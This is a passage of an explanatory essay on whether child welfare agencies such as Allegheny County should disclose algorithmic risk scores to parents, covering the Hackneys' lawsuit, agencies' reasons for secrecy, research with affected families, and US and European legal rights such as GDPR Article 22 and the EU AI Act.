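Only the practitioner's reasons could answer the Hackneys' question. The score gave them nothing they could act on, and even a perfect explanation of it would mostly concern old records and the decision to investigate, which had already been made. If they knew, for example, that the caseworker doubted the baby would get enough milk at home, they could ask for help with feeding and show that the baby was gaining weight.

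A worker's explanation of a decision can still be incomplete, because workers may misjudge how much a score influenced them, as one Allegheny screener did. So parents need to know that there was a score, and what raised it, to check whether the stated reasons are complete.

They also need this information to correct errors. In a survey of Allegheny call screeners from February 2017, nearly three quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11% saw one frequently. Screeners could report these scores, but a parent who cannot see the score cannot. The ACLU's audit of the tool found no way to amend past data, according to the MacArthur Foundation. However, the county says its model loses access to a report once Pennsylvania's rules require staff to erase it, which for an unfounded report can be after a year and 120 days.

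The Hackneys' federal lawsuit may clarify what happened. They sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors in 2024, and on 31 March 2026 a judge allowed the case to proceed, according to WPXI's *Federal judge clears family’s federal lawsuit against Allegheny County CYF to move*. Their lawyer alleges that the county unlawfully separates children from parents with intellectual disabilities. WPXI does not mention the algorithm, but NCCPR (2026), an advocacy group that Wexler leads, expects the algorithm to be, in effect, on trial. The Associated Press reported that the Justice Department had been investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled people, but NCCPR did not know whether that investigation was still open.

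### Reasons for withholding scores

Agencies have several reasons for keeping scores private, and some are stronger than others.

One reason to restrict access to scores is stigma. Allegheny County says it limits access because some children will be wrongly labelled as high risk. AISP's *Ethical considerations in predictive analytics* (2019), a set of slides about a model for offering families voluntary support, also lists stigma among the objections, along with surveillance, the lack of explicit consent and the need to protect the score. The risk of stigma is a good reason to keep a score from schools, landlords and most agency staff, but a weaker reason to keep it from the parents, who could decide for themselves whether to tell anyone.

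Another concern is prejudice. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the county withheld scores from investigators "so as not to bias them" and resisted the judge's demand because it did not want to influence the case. Trail's experiment suggests that this concern is reasonable. But the county could give the score to the parents' lawyer without giving it to the judge, and let the lawyer decide whether to raise it. The lawyer needs the score to find out whether the case began with a mistake.

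Erin Dalton, who ran Allegheny's human services department and now heads social services in New York City, told the Associated Press that parents who learned their scores might stop seeking help they needed. This could happen if parents saw that using a service had raised their score. But secrecy may also discourage parents from seeking help. Some of Frank's clients already wondered whether the county was watching them because they used public assistance, and she had no way to answer. No published trial has tested whether disclosure makes parents more or less willing to seek help.

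Allegheny's designers feared that workers would manipulate the score. Parents have much less opportunity to do so, since they cannot change the number of past referrals or a child's age. They could avoid services that might raise the score, but they could already try that using the published weights, so keeping one family's score secret adds little protection.

Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny's call screeners, was torn about sharing scores because the tool is so complex. A bare number could frighten a parent, and the remedy is to explain it. Thad Paul, a manager in Larimer County, thought withholding a score would be unethical because it was about the family's own "life and their history." He also wanted to reduce the agency's power over families.

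### What affected parents want

Research with parents suggests that disclosure would help, but that some parents object to more than secrecy. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. Participants' distrust of the existing system made them uncomfortable with algorithms. The researchers, who included two of the Allegheny tool's developers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, concluded that more transparency and better communication could make people more comfortable.

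In *Imagining New Futures Beyond Predictive Systems in Child Welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked whether agencies should use such models at all. The 35 participants in their seven workshops had either been affected by the system or worked in it. Participants worried that the models would preserve or worsen the child welfare system's existing problems. They proposed using data to support communities and suggested solutions that needed little or no technology. The two studies differ partly because Brown's team looked for ways to make people more comfortable with algorithms, while Stapleton's invited participants to imagine alternatives.

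*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, a newer Social Science Research Council study of New York, draws on 36 interviews with 13 Black parents and 1,300 pages of records. Some parents were reported to the hotline after seeking help with problems such as domestic violence or signs of postpartum depression. A therapist whom one parent trusted made such a report. The families did not know that ACS used scores. A sample of 13 parents is too small to show how common these experiences are, but their accounts suggest that some parents have reason to fear seeking help even if they never hear about a score.

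Parents also want the agency to hear their side. In an experiment in Poland, which NCCPR describes, more than 400 caseworkers read the same facts about a family, told either by a professional or by a family member. Those who read the professional's version reached more negative conclusions. The experiment did not involve risk scores, but it suggests that reading a parent's own account beside the agency's records might change how a worker interprets those records and what the worker decides.

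These studies mainly concern adults, and much less is known about what children think. A parent may care most about clearing her name, while a child may want to know who has been reading about him and whether he will have to move. Researchers could ask older children what they would want to know about a score without showing them their own scores.

Karlena Hamblin, a mother in Brooklyn who grew up in foster care, told The Markup that a childhood history with ACS "could be used against you when you're older." She does not know whether the model flagged her. Defector reports that the earlier version of the model factored in whether a parent had been abused as a child, so a record of harm to a child could later raise that person's score as a parent.

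### Rights in the United States

American parents have a constitutional right to care for their children, and a state must normally give them a fair hearing if it wants to take a child away. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide what procedures are fair by weighing three things: the person's interest, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards, and the cost and other burdens for the government. Parents have a very strong interest, and sending their lawyer a score would cost little. The agency's best argument is that disclosure would not prevent mistakes, because the judge relies on evidence from the investigation and never sees the score.

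That argument fits removal better than screening. The Allegheny score informs the decision whether to investigate, and parents generally have no right to a hearing before an agency opens an investigation. Dalton told the Associated Press that if a case goes to court, there are lawyers on both sides and a judge. But by then the family has already been investigated. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher, replied that the initial decision has the greatest effect on a child's life, because contact with an investigator increases the chance of removal.

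Courts have dealt with secret scoring in other fields. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a defendant's risk score at sentencing, even though the defendant could see only the score and not the software maker's secret method for calculating it. Allegheny parents have the opposite problem, since the county published the weights but withholds the score. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed teachers to pursue a due process claim over software ratings because the teachers had no meaningful way to check the ratings. Parents could make a similar argument, but a court would first have to accept that the score had contributed to their losing custody of their child.

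Disability law offers another way to challenge the Allegheny tool. Robyn Powell, a law professor, told the ABA Journal that the Americans with Disabilities Act prohibits screening criteria that single out disabled people. Putnam-Hornstein answered that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, including manual ones, considers parents' mental health and substance use. If she is right, a ruling against the tool on those grounds could affect manual assessments too.

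### Rights in Europe

European data protection law gives people more specific rights, but a practitioner's involvement can limit them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision normally falls outside this rule if a social worker genuinely weighs the evidence, but a signature alone may not be enough. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

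Two agencies could therefore use the same model and have different duties. Article 22 would probably not cover teams like those in Douglas County, which rarely changed a decision because of the score. An agency whose staff almost always accepted a default to investigate would be much closer to being covered.

When Article 22 applies, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that an organisation must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data, and that a formula alone is not enough. A parent would need something like the list of contributions described earlier. Even without an automated decision, the GDPR generally gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them. That could include a score, although national law can restrict access, for instance to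 protect a child.

The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, but it is uncertain whether a tool for screening child protection referrals would count as one. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, does not mention child protection, but it includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services. New York's housing voucher model would probably count if a European city used it. A model used to decide whom to investigate fits less well, because an investigation is not a benefit the family applied for. Annex III also covers tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime, but only when law enforcement authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use them.

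If a child protection model fell within Annex III, keeping a human in charge would not exempt it, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles people as high-risk. The agency would have to assign trained staff who could understand the tool's limits, watch for automation bias and override its output. It would also have to tell people that it was using the system to make or assist decisions about them. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

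Article 86 of the Act comes closest to what the Hackneys asked for. If a decision based on a listed system's output seriously affects a person, that person has the right to an explanation of the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken." Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that are not fully automated. A European parent could use it to ask a caseworker for reasons as well as a score, but only if the tool belonged on the list and the decision was based on its output.
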